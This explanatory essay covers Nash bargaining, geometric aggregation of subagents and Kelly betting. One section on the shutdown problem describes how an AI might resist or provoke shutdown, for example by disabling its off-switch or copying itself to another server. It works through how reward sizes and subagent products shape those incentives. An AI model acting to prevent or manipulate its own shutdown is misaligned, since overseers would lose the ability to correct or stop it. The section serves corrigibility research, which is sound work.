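# Zero-outcome aversion in Nash bargaining and geometric aggregation of subagents

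## Subagents, the product of gains and the disagreement point

In decision theory, an agent chooses among options according to its preferences. The usual model represents these with a single utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better. Some theorists instead model an agent as a group of members, often called subagents. Each subagent has its own utility function, and a rule combines their preferences into one choice. The whole group is called a composite agent.

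One well-known rule multiplies the members' gains from each option and selects the option with the largest product. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the rule as an account of how two rational people would divide the benefits of cooperating. Unlike a sum, the product is zero whenever even one member gains nothing, however much the others gain. An option with a product of zero for this reason is a zero outcome, and an agent that ranks every zero outcome below every option with some gain for all has zero-outcome aversion. This matters for AI safety because switching off an AI system might be a zero outcome, with no gain for one of the members that make up the system.

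### One agent with several members

The post *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of John and David, who must agree on one pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese, the default, least. In between, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Viewed as a single system, the pair will trade mushroom for pepperoni, because both prefer pepperoni. But the pair has no settled preference between pepperoni and anchovy, and will not have one until John and David adopt some way of weighing their tastes against each other.

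Adding up the subagents' utilities is a problem because the numbers in a utility function carry less information than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can measure how much better Bangkok is than Amsterdam by offering the traveller a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. But Amsterdam could just as well get 1 and Cardiff 5, in which case Bangkok gets 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both describe the same preferences.

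If $u$ represents someone's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. As in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, $a$ changes the unit and $b$ moves the zero, so a utility of zero has no meaning on its own.

These utilities don't support comparisons between people either. Two travellers could both have exactly the numbers above even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. Anyone who adds their utilities has to get an exchange rate from somewhere else, because the preferences don't determine one.

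### Gains and the Nash product

Nash set the zero of both bargainers' utility scales at the outcome in which they do not cooperate. This reference is now called the disagreement point, the utility each member has if the group reaches no agreement. A member's gain from an option is its utility from that option minus its utility at the disagreement point. Adding a constant to all of a member's utilities changes both numbers equally, so the gain stays the same.

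*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains that any single party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing to agree, whereas every other outcome needs everybody's consent. Each member can therefore veto an option that would leave it below its disagreement point.

With gains in hand, the rule is short. Write $u_i(x)$ for member $i$'s utility from option $x$, $d_i$ for its utility at the disagreement point and $w_i$ for its weight, where the weights are positive and sum to 1. The Nash product is

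$$N(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(u_i(x) - d_i\bigr)^{w_i}$$

and the Nash bargaining solution is the option that makes it largest. Nash's original version has equal weights, and he derived it from a handful of axioms. Unequal weights represent unequal bargaining power.

The product also avoids the unit problem. Multiplying one member's utilities by ten multiplies every option's product by ten, so the order of the options does not change. Kıbrıs illustrates this with the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff $t$ between 0 and 1, where the Union's gain is $1 - t$ and the candidate's is $t$. The product $t(1-t)$ is largest at a tariff of 1/2, and doubling the Union's payoffs does not change that. Replacing the candidate's payoff with $\sqrt{t}$ is a real change in preferences, because it makes the candidate more averse to risk. The tariff then falls to 1/3, which is a worse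 deal for the candidate.

Nash's own example shows that maximising the product of gains and maximising their sum can lead to different trades. Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60 and a sum of 17. If Bill instead gave up only the book for the same three things, he would gain 18 and Jack would gain 0. The sum would be 18, the highest that any swap of these goods can reach, but the product would be 0. A rule that maximised the sum could therefore choose a trade that doesn't benefit Jack, while a rule that maximised the product would choose the first trade, which has a slightly smaller sum but benefits both.

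### Multiplying as a kind of averaging

The Nash product above is also an average, the geometric expectation of the members' gains with their weights as probabilities. An ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results, while a geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. For a fair coin that pays 9 or 1, the ordinary expectation is 5 and the geometric expectation is $9^{1/2} \times 1^{1/2} = 3$. If any value with positive probability is zero, the geometric expectation is zero.

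Logarithms turn this back into addition. As long as all gains are positive,

$$\ln N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ln\bigl(u_i(x) - d_i\bigr)$$

A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the same option maximises both the product and this weighted sum of logarithms.

The logarithmic form shows where zero-outcome aversion comes from. The logarithm of 1 is 0, that of 0.1 is about −2.3, and that of 0.01 is about −4.6. Each further tenfold cut subtracts about 2.3 more, so a member's term goes to minus infinity as its gain approaches zero. With two equally weighted members, a tenfold increase in one member's gain offsets a tenfold cut in the other's, but no finite increase can offset a cut to zero.

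Weights change the trade-off between members' gains, but a zero gain still makes the product zero. If one member has a weight of 0.1 and the other 0.9, the second member's gain needs to rise by only about 29 percent to make up for a tenfold cut in the first's. But zero raised to the power 0.1 is still zero, so a zero gain has the same effect however little bargaining power the member has.

Probabilities can be multiplied in the same way. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), each member has a probability distribution over outcomes, and the composite combines these by logarithmic pooling, which takes their weighted geometric mean and rescales it to sum to one. A member's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. Every member can expect more welfare under the pooled distribution than under its own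 if there are three or more possible outcomes, but not if there are only two. The paper sets aside the arithmetic average because it amounts to a random dictatorship, in which one member is drawn by lot to decide for the group and a member with sharply opposed preferences can do very badly. But under logarithmic pooling, any member with positive weight can rule out an outcome by giving it probability zero.

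### A worked example

Suppose a composite agent has two equally weighted members and must take one of three options outright, with no lotteries between them.

| Option | Gains | Sum | Product of gains | Geometric expectation | Weighted sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1) | 10 | 9 | 3 | 1.10 |
| B | (4, 4) | 8 | 16 | 4 | 1.39 |
| C | (100, 0) | 100 | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |

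Maximising the sum selects C by a wide margin and puts B last, whereas maximising the product selects B and puts C last. The last two columns necessarily give the same ranking as the product. Even if the first member gained a million from C, the product would still rank C last.

Which option has the largest sum depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Using units a thousand times smaller for the second member's utility changes its gains to 1,000, 4,000 and 0. The sums are then 1,009, 4,004 and 100, so B has the largest, although nobody's preferences have changed. The products become 9,000, 16,000 and 0, in the same order as before.

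The product also depends on where the zero is. If the second member's utility at the disagreement point were one unit lower, its gains would be 2, 5 and 1, the products would be 18, 20 and 100, and C would win easily, though again no preference would have changed. Even with the original disagreement point, C wins if it gives the second member a gain of more than 0.16. So the product rules out options that give a member no gain, but it doesn't especially protect members who gain little. Whether a member's gain is zero depends entirely on the disagreement point.

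The product should be compared only across options that leave no member worse off than disagreement. Otherwise, an option D with gains of (−5, −4) would have a product of 20, the highest of all, even though both members would rather have no agreement. With unequal weights, the formula may not yield a real number, since it can involve a fractional power of a negative number. Nash avoided this by maximizing only over points where neither bargainer falls below zero, and Kıbrıs builds the same restriction into the general rule.

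An option with a gain of exactly zero passes the filter, so C is still available to the agent. It has the lowest score an available option can have, which is also the score of disagreement. If A and B were unavailable, the product would rank C and no agreement equally, even though C gives one member 100 and leaves the other no worse off. Bargaining theory usually avoids this odd result by assuming that at least one available agreement makes everybody better off.

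### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor seeks the instruction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed it for an agent with a shutdown button. They also required that the agent build only successors that obey the button, and that it otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses a shorter version, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues goals competently. The problem is difficult because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch or copy itself to another server if it can. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that existing arguments show the problem to be hard in the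 cases that matter most, where the agent would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad also drops the ban on seeking shutdown, since it may be desirable for the agent to encourage shutdown in such a case.

The arbitrary numbers in utility functions cause trouble here even without multiplying. Soares and colleagues tried giving an agent its ordinary utility function if the shutdown button stays unpressed and a second one, which rewards shutting down, if someone presses it. On its own, the second function works with any reward that makes shutting down score higher than carrying on, but the size of the reward matters once the two functions are joined. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half. The agent can lower that chance to a tenth or raise it to nine tenths, but either reduces the value of its work to 9. If the reward for shutting down is 2, leaving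 the button alone has an expected value of 6 and hindering the press has 8.3. If the reward is 20, leaving it alone has 15 and provoking the press has 18.9. Both kinds of interference lower the expected value only if the reward is close to 10.

How an agent combines its goals also matters to Thorstad's criticism of the standard argument that agents will resist shutdown. Staying on may serve one goal, but other goals, such as respect for what people want, can pull against it, so we can't infer the agent's behaviour without knowing what its goals are and how it balances them. The Nash product is an unusually strict way to balance them. If shutdown gives some member no gain, the composite agent will rank it below any option that gives every member a small gain, however much shutdown benefits the other members. The same strictness can also favour shutdown. In the design that *Nash Bargaining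 between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* examines, one member wants the system to obey the shutdown button and gets zero when it disobeys, so carrying on after a press makes the product zero. To predict how a composite agent that multiplies gains will treat shutdown, we therefore need to know whether shutdown is a zero outcome for some member.

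## The case for letting one member's zero rule an option out

In the worked example, the product ranks option C last, although C gives one member a gain of 100 and leaves the other no worse off. Defenders of the product think this is usually right, mainly because members' utilities have no common unit. Without one, a composite agent has no basis for judging that one member's gain of 100 makes up for another's gain of zero.

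### Nash's axioms

Nash did not begin with the product. He listed conditions, or axioms, that a bargain between two rational people should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. The bargainers in his model can agree to any lottery over the available outcomes, and at least one available agreement gives both of them some gain. In modern terms, the axioms are:

- Pareto optimality: the rule never selects an option if another available option is better for everyone.
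- Symmetry: if the bargainers' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of someone's utilities makes no difference to which option the rule selects.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule selects an option from a large set, it also selects that option from any smaller set that still contains it.

The proof starts with the option that has the largest product of gains, with units chosen so that each bargainer gains 1 from it. No available option can then have gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose, for example, that one had gains of (3, 0). A lottery with a 10 percent chance of it and a 90 percent chance of (1, 1) would have expected gains of (1.2, 0.9) and a product of 1.08, so (1, 1) would not have had the largest product. Every available option therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which gains add up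 to at most 2. In that larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1) as the solution. Since (1, 1) is also in the original set, the independence axiom makes it the solution there too.

The resulting rule never selects a zero outcome when both bargainers could gain, even though Nash did not assume this.

Economists have argued most about the last axiom. Removing options can weaken a bargainer's position by taking away her best possible outcomes, yet the axiom requires the bargain to stay the same. Kıbrıs notes that this controversy motivated the best-known alternative, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which sets gains in proportion to the most that each bargainer could get. With two bargainers, this rule also gives both some gain, so maximizing the product isn't the only way to rule out zeros.

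With more than two bargainers, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can select no agreement even when everyone could gain from one. Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* gives an example in which three bargainers can have gains of (0, 1, 1) or (1, 0, 1), or any lottery between these and no agreement. Each bargainer's highest possible gain is 1, so the rule requires equal gains. But the third bargainer's expected gain is always the sum of the other two's, so the gains are equal only if all three are zero, and the rule selects no agreement. The Nash solution is a coin flip between the two agreements, with expected gains of (1/2, 1/2, 1). Nash's axioms extend to any number of bargainers, which matters for an agent with many members.

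### Strict gain as a premise

In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) replaced Nash's Pareto optimality axiom with strong individual rationality, the condition that everyone gets strictly more than they would at the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the only one that satisfies this condition and Nash's other three axioms.

The main step of the proof shows that a rule meeting the new condition can't waste possible gains. Suppose two bargainers can have any gains that add up to at most 10, and a rule selects (2, 4) even though (4, 4) is available. Now halve all of the first bargainer's gains. The new set lies inside the old one and still contains (2, 4), because (4, 4) has become (2, 4). By the independence axiom, the rule must select (2, 4) again. But halving the gains only changed the first bargainer's units, so by scale invariance the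 rule must select (1, 4). It can't select both points, so it can't have selected (2, 4) from the original set. The same reasoning excludes any other choice that leaves room for improvement. The rule is therefore Pareto optimal, and by Nash's theorem it must be the Nash bargaining solution.

The argument works only if gains are above zero, because shrinking the set leaves a gain of zero unchanged. For example, a rule that always selects no agreement wastes every possible gain, but its outcome stays at (0, 0) when the set shrinks, so no contradiction arises. Strong individual rationality excludes this rule by requiring every member to gain more than zero.

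Refusing zeros can therefore be a premise of the Nash solution as well as a side effect of multiplying gains. This helps the defenders, because the premise is easy to justify when a bargainer who gains nothing has no reason to sign. Roth notes that people generally consider individual rationality more elementary than Pareto optimality, which concerns what is good for the bargainers collectively.

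However, the theorem holds under a much weaker premise than this one. Roth notes in a footnote that it's enough to require that nobody ends up below the disagreement point and that the rule selects something other than disagreement in at least one case. Anbarci and Sun (2011), in *Weakest collective rationality and the Nash bargaining solution*, derived the same solution from a condition weaker than both Roth's and Nash's. Mori (2017), in *Two simple characterizations of the Nash bargaining solution*, used a condition that compares the solution only with the disagreement point. Almost any requirement that agreement should beat disagreement is enough, so it must mostly be the other axioms that single out the product. Someone who rejects scale invariance or the independence axiom can agree that everybody should gain and still not accept the product.

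Roth's premise, strong individual rationality, matters more when members have unequal power. Without symmetry, Nash's axioms allow any of the weighted products, and the version in Kıbrıs includes weights of zero. A member with zero weight can end up with nothing. Roth's premise excludes zero weights, so even a member with very little power must get something.

### From choosing to ranking

These theorems are about which option a group selects when everybody could gain. They don't rank the options the group rejects, so they don't directly support zero-outcome aversion, which ranks all options. The gains are also expected gains. Nash notes that a fair bargain might use a lottery to decide who benefits, so only one person may gain in the end.

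But scale invariance also supports a short argument about rankings. Suppose a composite agent ranks C, with gains of (100, 0), above B, with gains of (4, 4). If units don't matter, we can multiply the second member's gains by 50. C stays the same and B becomes (4, 200), so the agent must also rank (100, 0) above (4, 200). If it treats its members alike, it must rank (0, 100) above (200, 4) as well. And if it prefers more for everyone, it must rank (4, 200) above (0, 100) and (200, 4) above (100, 0). Put together, these rankings go in a circle:

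$$(100,0) \succ (4,200) \succ (0,100) \succ (200,4) \succ (100,0)$$

So an agent that ranks C above B has to compare its members' units, favour one member, sometimes prefer an option that gives every member less, or have circular preferences. The same argument works for other numbers, and I would rest the defenders' case mainly on it. Most people who find it absurd to rank C below B are probably reading the 100 and the 4 as amounts of the same unit.

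### One scale for the utilitarian and the egalitarian

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, gives an ethical justification for the product. He considers someone choosing for a group without knowing which member they are. A utilitarian in this position maximises average utility, weighting each member by the chance of being that member. An egalitarian maximises the utility of whoever is worst off. Both need a common scale for comparing members' utilities, and both approaches fail if the scale is bad. If Cookie Monster gets an enormous amount of utility from every cookie, the utilitarian spends almost everything on cookies. If Oscar the Grouch's utility can only range from zero to a tiny number, the egalitarian spends almost everything on Oscar.

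Garrabrant's solution is to use a scale on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree. This requires a weight and a zero point for each member, the use of lotteries, and at least one option that gives every member positive utility. Under these conditions, such a scale always exists, and the option they agree on is the Nash solution.

In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, the Union gains $1-t$ from a tariff of $t$, and the more risk-averse candidate gains $\sqrt{t}$. On these scales, the sum of the gains is largest at a tariff of 0.25, the worse-off side's gain at about 0.38, and the product of the gains at 1/3. If we multiply the Union's gains by 1.5 and the candidate's by about 1.73, both equal 1 at a tariff of 1/3. The product is still largest at that tariff, and now the sum and the worse-off side's gain are too.

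The general proof likewise starts from the option with the largest product and rescales everyone's utility there to 1. Suppose another option had an average above 1. Shifting a little probability towards it would raise the average logarithm too, because near 1 a logarithm rises at the same rate as the number. But then the original option would not have had the largest product. So the utilitarian can't do better than an average of 1. The egalitarian can't do better either, since lifting the worst-off member above 1 would also lift the average above 1.

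Nash's proof contains the same rescaling step. In a 2023 paper on the Nash solution, Rachmilevitch credits the result about the two ideals to Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1969. With three or more members, the utilitarian and the egalitarian can agree on different options depending on how the members' utilities are scaled. Garrabrant gets a unique answer by having the egalitarian insist on equal utility for everybody.

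The condition that everyone can have positive utility at once is essential. If two members want exactly opposite things, any gain for one is a loss for the other. The best available product is then zero, and no rescaling can turn a gain of zero into 1.

Even where the condition holds, the argument is weaker than it looks. The scale comes from the Nash solution, so it isn't independent evidence for that solution. The candidate country's gains are multiplied by 1.73 only because that factor makes the two answers match, and a different set of options would need a different factor. The rescaling also stops Oscar from taking everything, but only by treating his bazillionth as if it were as important as anyone else's gain. A member that barely cares about the outcome can therefore reduce an option's score to zero as easily as one that cares a great deal.

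### Splitting 100 dollars

Geometric utilitarianism ranks options by a weighted geometric average of people's utilities. Its defenders argue that it can favour a compromise where a weighted sum can't. Suppose Alice and Bob are to share 100 dollars, and each one's utility rises linearly with the money they receive. If a dollar for one of them adds more to the weighted sum than a dollar for the other, the sum is largest when that person gets everything. If a dollar for either adds the same amount, every split has the same total, so the sum doesn't favour 50–50 over 100–0.

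The product, by contrast, divides the money in proportion to the weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, Alice gets 70 dollars and Bob gets 30. Small changes in the weights also have small effects. Moving Alice's weight from 0.501 to 0.499 costs her 20 cents under the product, but the whole 100 dollars under the sum. If Alice and Bob can't divide the item, such as a hat, the product favours a lottery with chances equal to the weights, while the sum again favours one person or ranks every lottery equally.

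This is a good argument for compromise, but it doesn't establish zero-outcome aversion. Adding the square roots of the gains would also split the money 50–50 between equals, yet this rule has no special aversion to zeros. It gives C a score of 10 and B a score of 4, so it selects C. Defenders of the product can reply that the square-root rule depends on units. If we multiply the second member's gains by 100, B scores 22 and the rule selects B instead.

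A critic might also doubt that the example needs a new rule. Money usually matters less to people the more they have. If Alice's and Bob's utilities rose with the logarithm of the money, an ordinary weighted sum would divide it the same way the product does. The appeal of the 70–30 split may therefore come from the diminishing value of money, which the example assumes away.

### Harsanyi's theorem

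The standard objection to the product rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi proved that if the members' preferences and the group's preferences all obey the usual axioms of expected utility theory, and the group goes along with its members whenever they are unanimous, then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The theorem works because expected utility is an ordinary average. A lottery with equal chances of two options gives each member a utility halfway between the two, and it must do the same for the group. The group's utility must therefore be linear in its members' utilities, as a weighted sum is and a product isn't. Giving the hat to Alice has gains of (1, 0) and giving it to Bob has gains of (0, 1), so both have a product of 0. Flipping a coin for it has expected gains of (1/2, 1/2) and a product of 1/4. A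 group that maximises the product of expected gains would thus rather flip a coin than have either result for certain. An expected-utility maximiser can't have this preference, since it never ranks a lottery above the best of the possible outcomes.

Defenders of the product accept this and give up the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that mixing the same third outcome into two options doesn't change which is better. An agent that treats zeros as infinitely bad also breaks the continuity axiom. Defenders read Harsanyi's theorem as an impossibility result, showing that if a group obeys all of the axioms, its choices can't always reflect a deal its members would have accepted.

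Suppose two AIs are thinking of merging. One wants at least 60 percent of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, the other wants at least 60 percent turned into staples, and neither cares about smaller amounts. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue only the goal with the better chance of success, even if the difference were tiny. An AI that knew its own goal had the slightly worse chance would refuse to merge. But both might agree to a successor that gives each goal an even chance of being pursued.

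This example supports bargaining before the merger, but not necessarily multiplying utilities afterwards. The two AIs could flip the coin themselves and then build a successor that wants only paperclips or only staples, which would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. More generally, members could use the product of their utilities once to choose a bargain, set weights under which a sum also favours that bargain, and use the weighted sum from then on. The composite agent would then have no zero-outcome aversion. So the defenders' reply is more convincing for a group whose members must keep consenting than for one whose members have merged permanently.

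### Groups with many members

Options that benefit everyone are hard to find in a large group. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of gaining nothing from an option, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member gains nothing is about 10 percent with 10 members, 63 percent with 100 and over 99.99 percent with 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to vetoes if each member instead has a 1 percent chance of ending up below its disagreement point. A composite agent with very many members might reject nearly every option it considers.

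Lotteries make this less of a problem. Imagine 100 members, each with a favourite option that gives it a gain of 1 and the others a gain of 0. Each of these options is a zero outcome, but a lottery that picks among them with equal probability gives everyone an expected gain of 0.01. If each member has some option that benefits it and harms nobody, a lottery over those options can give everyone an expected gain.

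Lotteries don't help if two members want exactly opposite things. A coalition of people could solve this by leaving out someone who opposes everything it wants to do, since it gains nothing from that person's agreement. It's less clear how this would work inside a single agent, where the members may not be free to expel each other and the designer would have to decide whose interests count.

Members who gain little also have even less protection in a large group. With 100 equally weighted members, cutting one member's gain to a millionth lowers the geometric expectation by only about 13 percent, but cutting it to zero still makes the whole expectation zero. Someone who cares about fairness would probably want the expectation to fall more gradually as a member's gain approaches zero.

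### What people choose

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people favour the product or the sum. Adults in the United States imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". Depending on the scenario, the proposals shortened waits or journeys, lengthened lives, or made medical visits cheaper.

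In the main set of scenarios, each proposal gave every group a benefit of 1, 51 or 101 units. For example, one proposal saved the three groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, while another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). The sum and the product favored different proposals in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. The researchers used 18 of these in four contexts each, with three participants per scenario and context, which gave 216 responses under each of four conditions.

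The conditions differed in the charts participants saw. In one, the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area, and in another, the proposal with the largest product formed the box with the largest volume.

| Charts shown | Chose the proposal with the largest product | Chose the proposal with the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
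| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Participants favoured the product in every condition, and by the widest margin when they saw only the area chart, which should have helped the sum. The product also did better than a rule that maximises the smallest benefit. When Moore and colleagues compared it with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, participants preferred the product's choice at every penalty size where the two rules disagreed.

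The result without charts is less reliable. When the product and the sum favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses (42 percent) picked it, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. Many participants apparently struggled with the bare numbers. The wording may also have mattered, since a "compromise" suggests something for everyone. A question about the best policy might have produced different answers.

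The experiment also provides little evidence about zeros, because no group got nothing. The researchers kept all benefits at 1 or more to avoid problems with the product, and they multiplied the benefits directly, so a benefit of 1 left the product of the other two unchanged. A preference for 51 dollars each over 1, 101 and 101 doesn't require zero-outcome aversion, because adding the square roots of the benefits also narrowly favors the equal split (21.4 against 21.1).

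A direct test could ask people to choose between saving three groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars and saving each group 20 dollars. The unequal proposal has the higher product, 10,201 against 8,000. If the unequal proposal saved the first group nothing instead of one dollar, its product would be zero, and the equal proposal would have the higher product even if it saved each group only a cent. People with zero-outcome aversion would also switch to the equal proposal, whereas people who merely dislike inequality would hardly react to the loss of a dollar.

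## Kelly betting and the dispute over risking everything

Another defence of multiplying comes from gambling, where zero means having no money left. If a gambler reinvests their winnings, their fortune is multiplied by some factor each round, so one total loss ends the game. Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler chooses the stake that maximises the geometric expectation of wealth or, equivalently, the expected logarithm of wealth.

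The geometric expectation of a gambler's wealth has the same formula as the Nash product. The possible outcomes of a bet replace the members, their probabilities replace the weights, and the gambler's wealth in each outcome replaces the gains. Any chance of ending up with nothing therefore makes this expectation zero.

### How much to stake

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private wire before betting closes. The wire is noisy, so each tip is right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q = 1 - p$. The odds are even, so a one-dollar bet wins or loses a dollar.

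Staking everything each time gives the highest average wealth. If $p$ is 0.6, the average grows by 20 percent a round. But one wrong tip leaves the gambler broke, and the chance of getting through ten rounds without one is 0.6 percent. The average is high only because the few gamblers who survive have 1,024 times their original money.

Suppose the gambler instead stakes the same fraction $f$ of their current wealth each time. A win multiplies their wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. Over many rounds the share of wins approaches $p$, so the growth rate per round, measured in logarithms, approaches

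$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + q\ln(1-f)$$

The best stake is where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{p}{1+f} = \frac{q}{1-f} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(1-f) = q(1+f) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = p - q$$

The last step uses $p + q = 1$. If $p$ is one half or less, the gambler should stake nothing.

For $p = 0.6$, the best stake is 20 percent of current wealth, and wealth then grows by about 2 percent a round. The table shows the effect of one round on 100 dollars at different stakes.

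| Stake | Average wealth | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 102 | 101.5 |
| 20% | 104 | 102.0 |
| 40% | 108 | 99.8 |
| 50% | 110 | 96.7 |
| 99% | 119.8 | 24.0 |
| 100% | 120 | 0 |

The average keeps rising with the stake, but the geometric expectation peaks at a stake of 20 percent. At 40 percent, twice the best stake, the growth rate is already slightly negative. At 99 percent, a loss turns 100 dollars into one dollar, and the gambler needs seven wins in a row to recover. At 100 percent, a loss leaves nothing to bet, so the gambler can never recover, and the growth rate is minus infinity.

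We can also get the 20 percent stake by dividing the money between the outcomes. *Unpacking geometric rationality*, an explanation of Garrabrant's ideas, applies this to a coin with a 60 percent chance of heads. The gambler has 100 dollars and bets 60 on heads and 40 on tails. The 40 dollars on tails cancels 40 of the dollars on heads, which leaves a net bet of 20 dollars on heads. This is the same proportional split that the weighted product gave Alice and Bob, although Alice and Bob both exist and only one side of the coin comes up.

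### The long run

The usual defence of the Kelly criterion is based on long-run performance, not fairness between outcomes. Kelly showed that in an endless game, a gambler who bets the best fixed fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. According to Ziemba and MacLean's *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, Leo Breiman extended this result in 1961 to a much wider range of rival strategies. Breiman also showed that the Kelly bettor reaches a sufficiently distant target in the shortest expected time.

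Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, considers a gambler who can bet at even odds once a day for 20 days, with a two-thirds chance of winning each time. Staking everything every day multiplies the gambler's money by 315 on average, but bankrupts them with probability 0.9997. The Kelly stake, one third of their current money each day, multiplies it by only about 8 on average, but the median gambler ends up with about two and a half times what they started with.

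This argument doesn't assume that money has logarithmic utility. Kelly wrote that the reason for using the logarithm has "nothing to do with the value function" the gambler attaches to money. Wealth multiplies over repeated bets, so its logarithm adds up, and the law of large numbers then makes the average growth rate predictable. *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, a blog post, defends the rule similarly, arguing that few people know their own utility function but most want a way of acting that they can repeat without risking ruin.

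However, *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the Kelly bettor's advantage may take many rounds to appear when the bets are risky. With the 60 percent coin, someone who stakes 20 percent has about a 70 percent chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10 percent after 100 flips, and about a 94 percent chance after 1,000.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor will almost surely end up richer, but denied that this makes the rule best for everyone. He argued in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in 2011) that someone whose utility isn't logarithmic can do better by their own standards with a different stake, however many rounds they play. The probability of finishing ahead doesn't reflect how much the gambler wins or loses in the remaining cases, and some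 people care a lot about those cases.

In letters to the finance professor William Ziemba, Samuelson described three investors. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth $w$, Dick's is $\ln w$ and Harriet's is $-1/w$. Dick would stake 20 percent of his wealth on the 60 percent coin, which is the Kelly fraction, while Tom would stake about 38 percent and Harriet 10 percent.

Playing more rounds doesn't move Tom's and Harriet's stakes closer to Dick's. With Tom's utility function, each round multiplies expected utility by a factor that depends only on the stake, so the best stake for one round is also the best for a thousand. That factor is 1.0198 for Tom's stake and 1.0150 for Dick's Kelly stake. After 100 rounds, Tom's stake gives him about 60 percent more expected utility than Dick's would.

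Yet Tom will probably finish far behind Dick. In a typical run of 60 wins and 40 losses, Tom turns 100 dollars into 111, while Dick turns it into 749. Tom's extra expected utility comes from unusually lucky runs, and he isn't making a mistake if he values money this way. Samuelson likewise accepted losing such a contest. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted in 2011), he granted that the Kelly bettor will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

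Kelly had already conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, whether to stake everything depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. Not all measures of long-term growth favour the Kelly stake. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* uses the average logarithmic growth divided by its standard deviation, and on this measure the best stake on the 60 percent coin is zero.

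### Ziemba's reply

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, agrees that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. The Kelly criterion maximises expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, and a Kelly bettor can lose a lot of money even after a long series of good bets. Ziemba still defends the rule as a practical way to grow money, often with stakes below the full Kelly amount.

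He illustrates both sides with a simulation. A gambler starts with 1,000 dollars and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 percent of the stake. In 1,000 runs with the full Kelly stake, the median final wealth was 17,269 dollars and 166 runs finished above 100,000 dollars, but the worst run ended with 18 dollars. With half the Kelly stake, the median fell to 8,043 dollars and only one run finished above 100,000 dollars, but the worst run ended with 145 dollars.

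Ziemba notes that a Kelly bettor who doesn't borrow never goes completely broke, as long as money is infinitely divisible, because they always hold something back. But ending up with 18 dollars is still very bad. Like the Nash product, the Kelly rule prevents a fall to zero but does little to prevent a fall close to it.

Ziemba also quotes a distinction made by the economist Harry Markowitz. As the game gets longer, the Kelly criterion approaches the best result for an investor who cares about the growth rate they achieve, but not for one who cares about final wealth and has one of Samuelson's other utility functions. The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics but disagree about what an investor should want.

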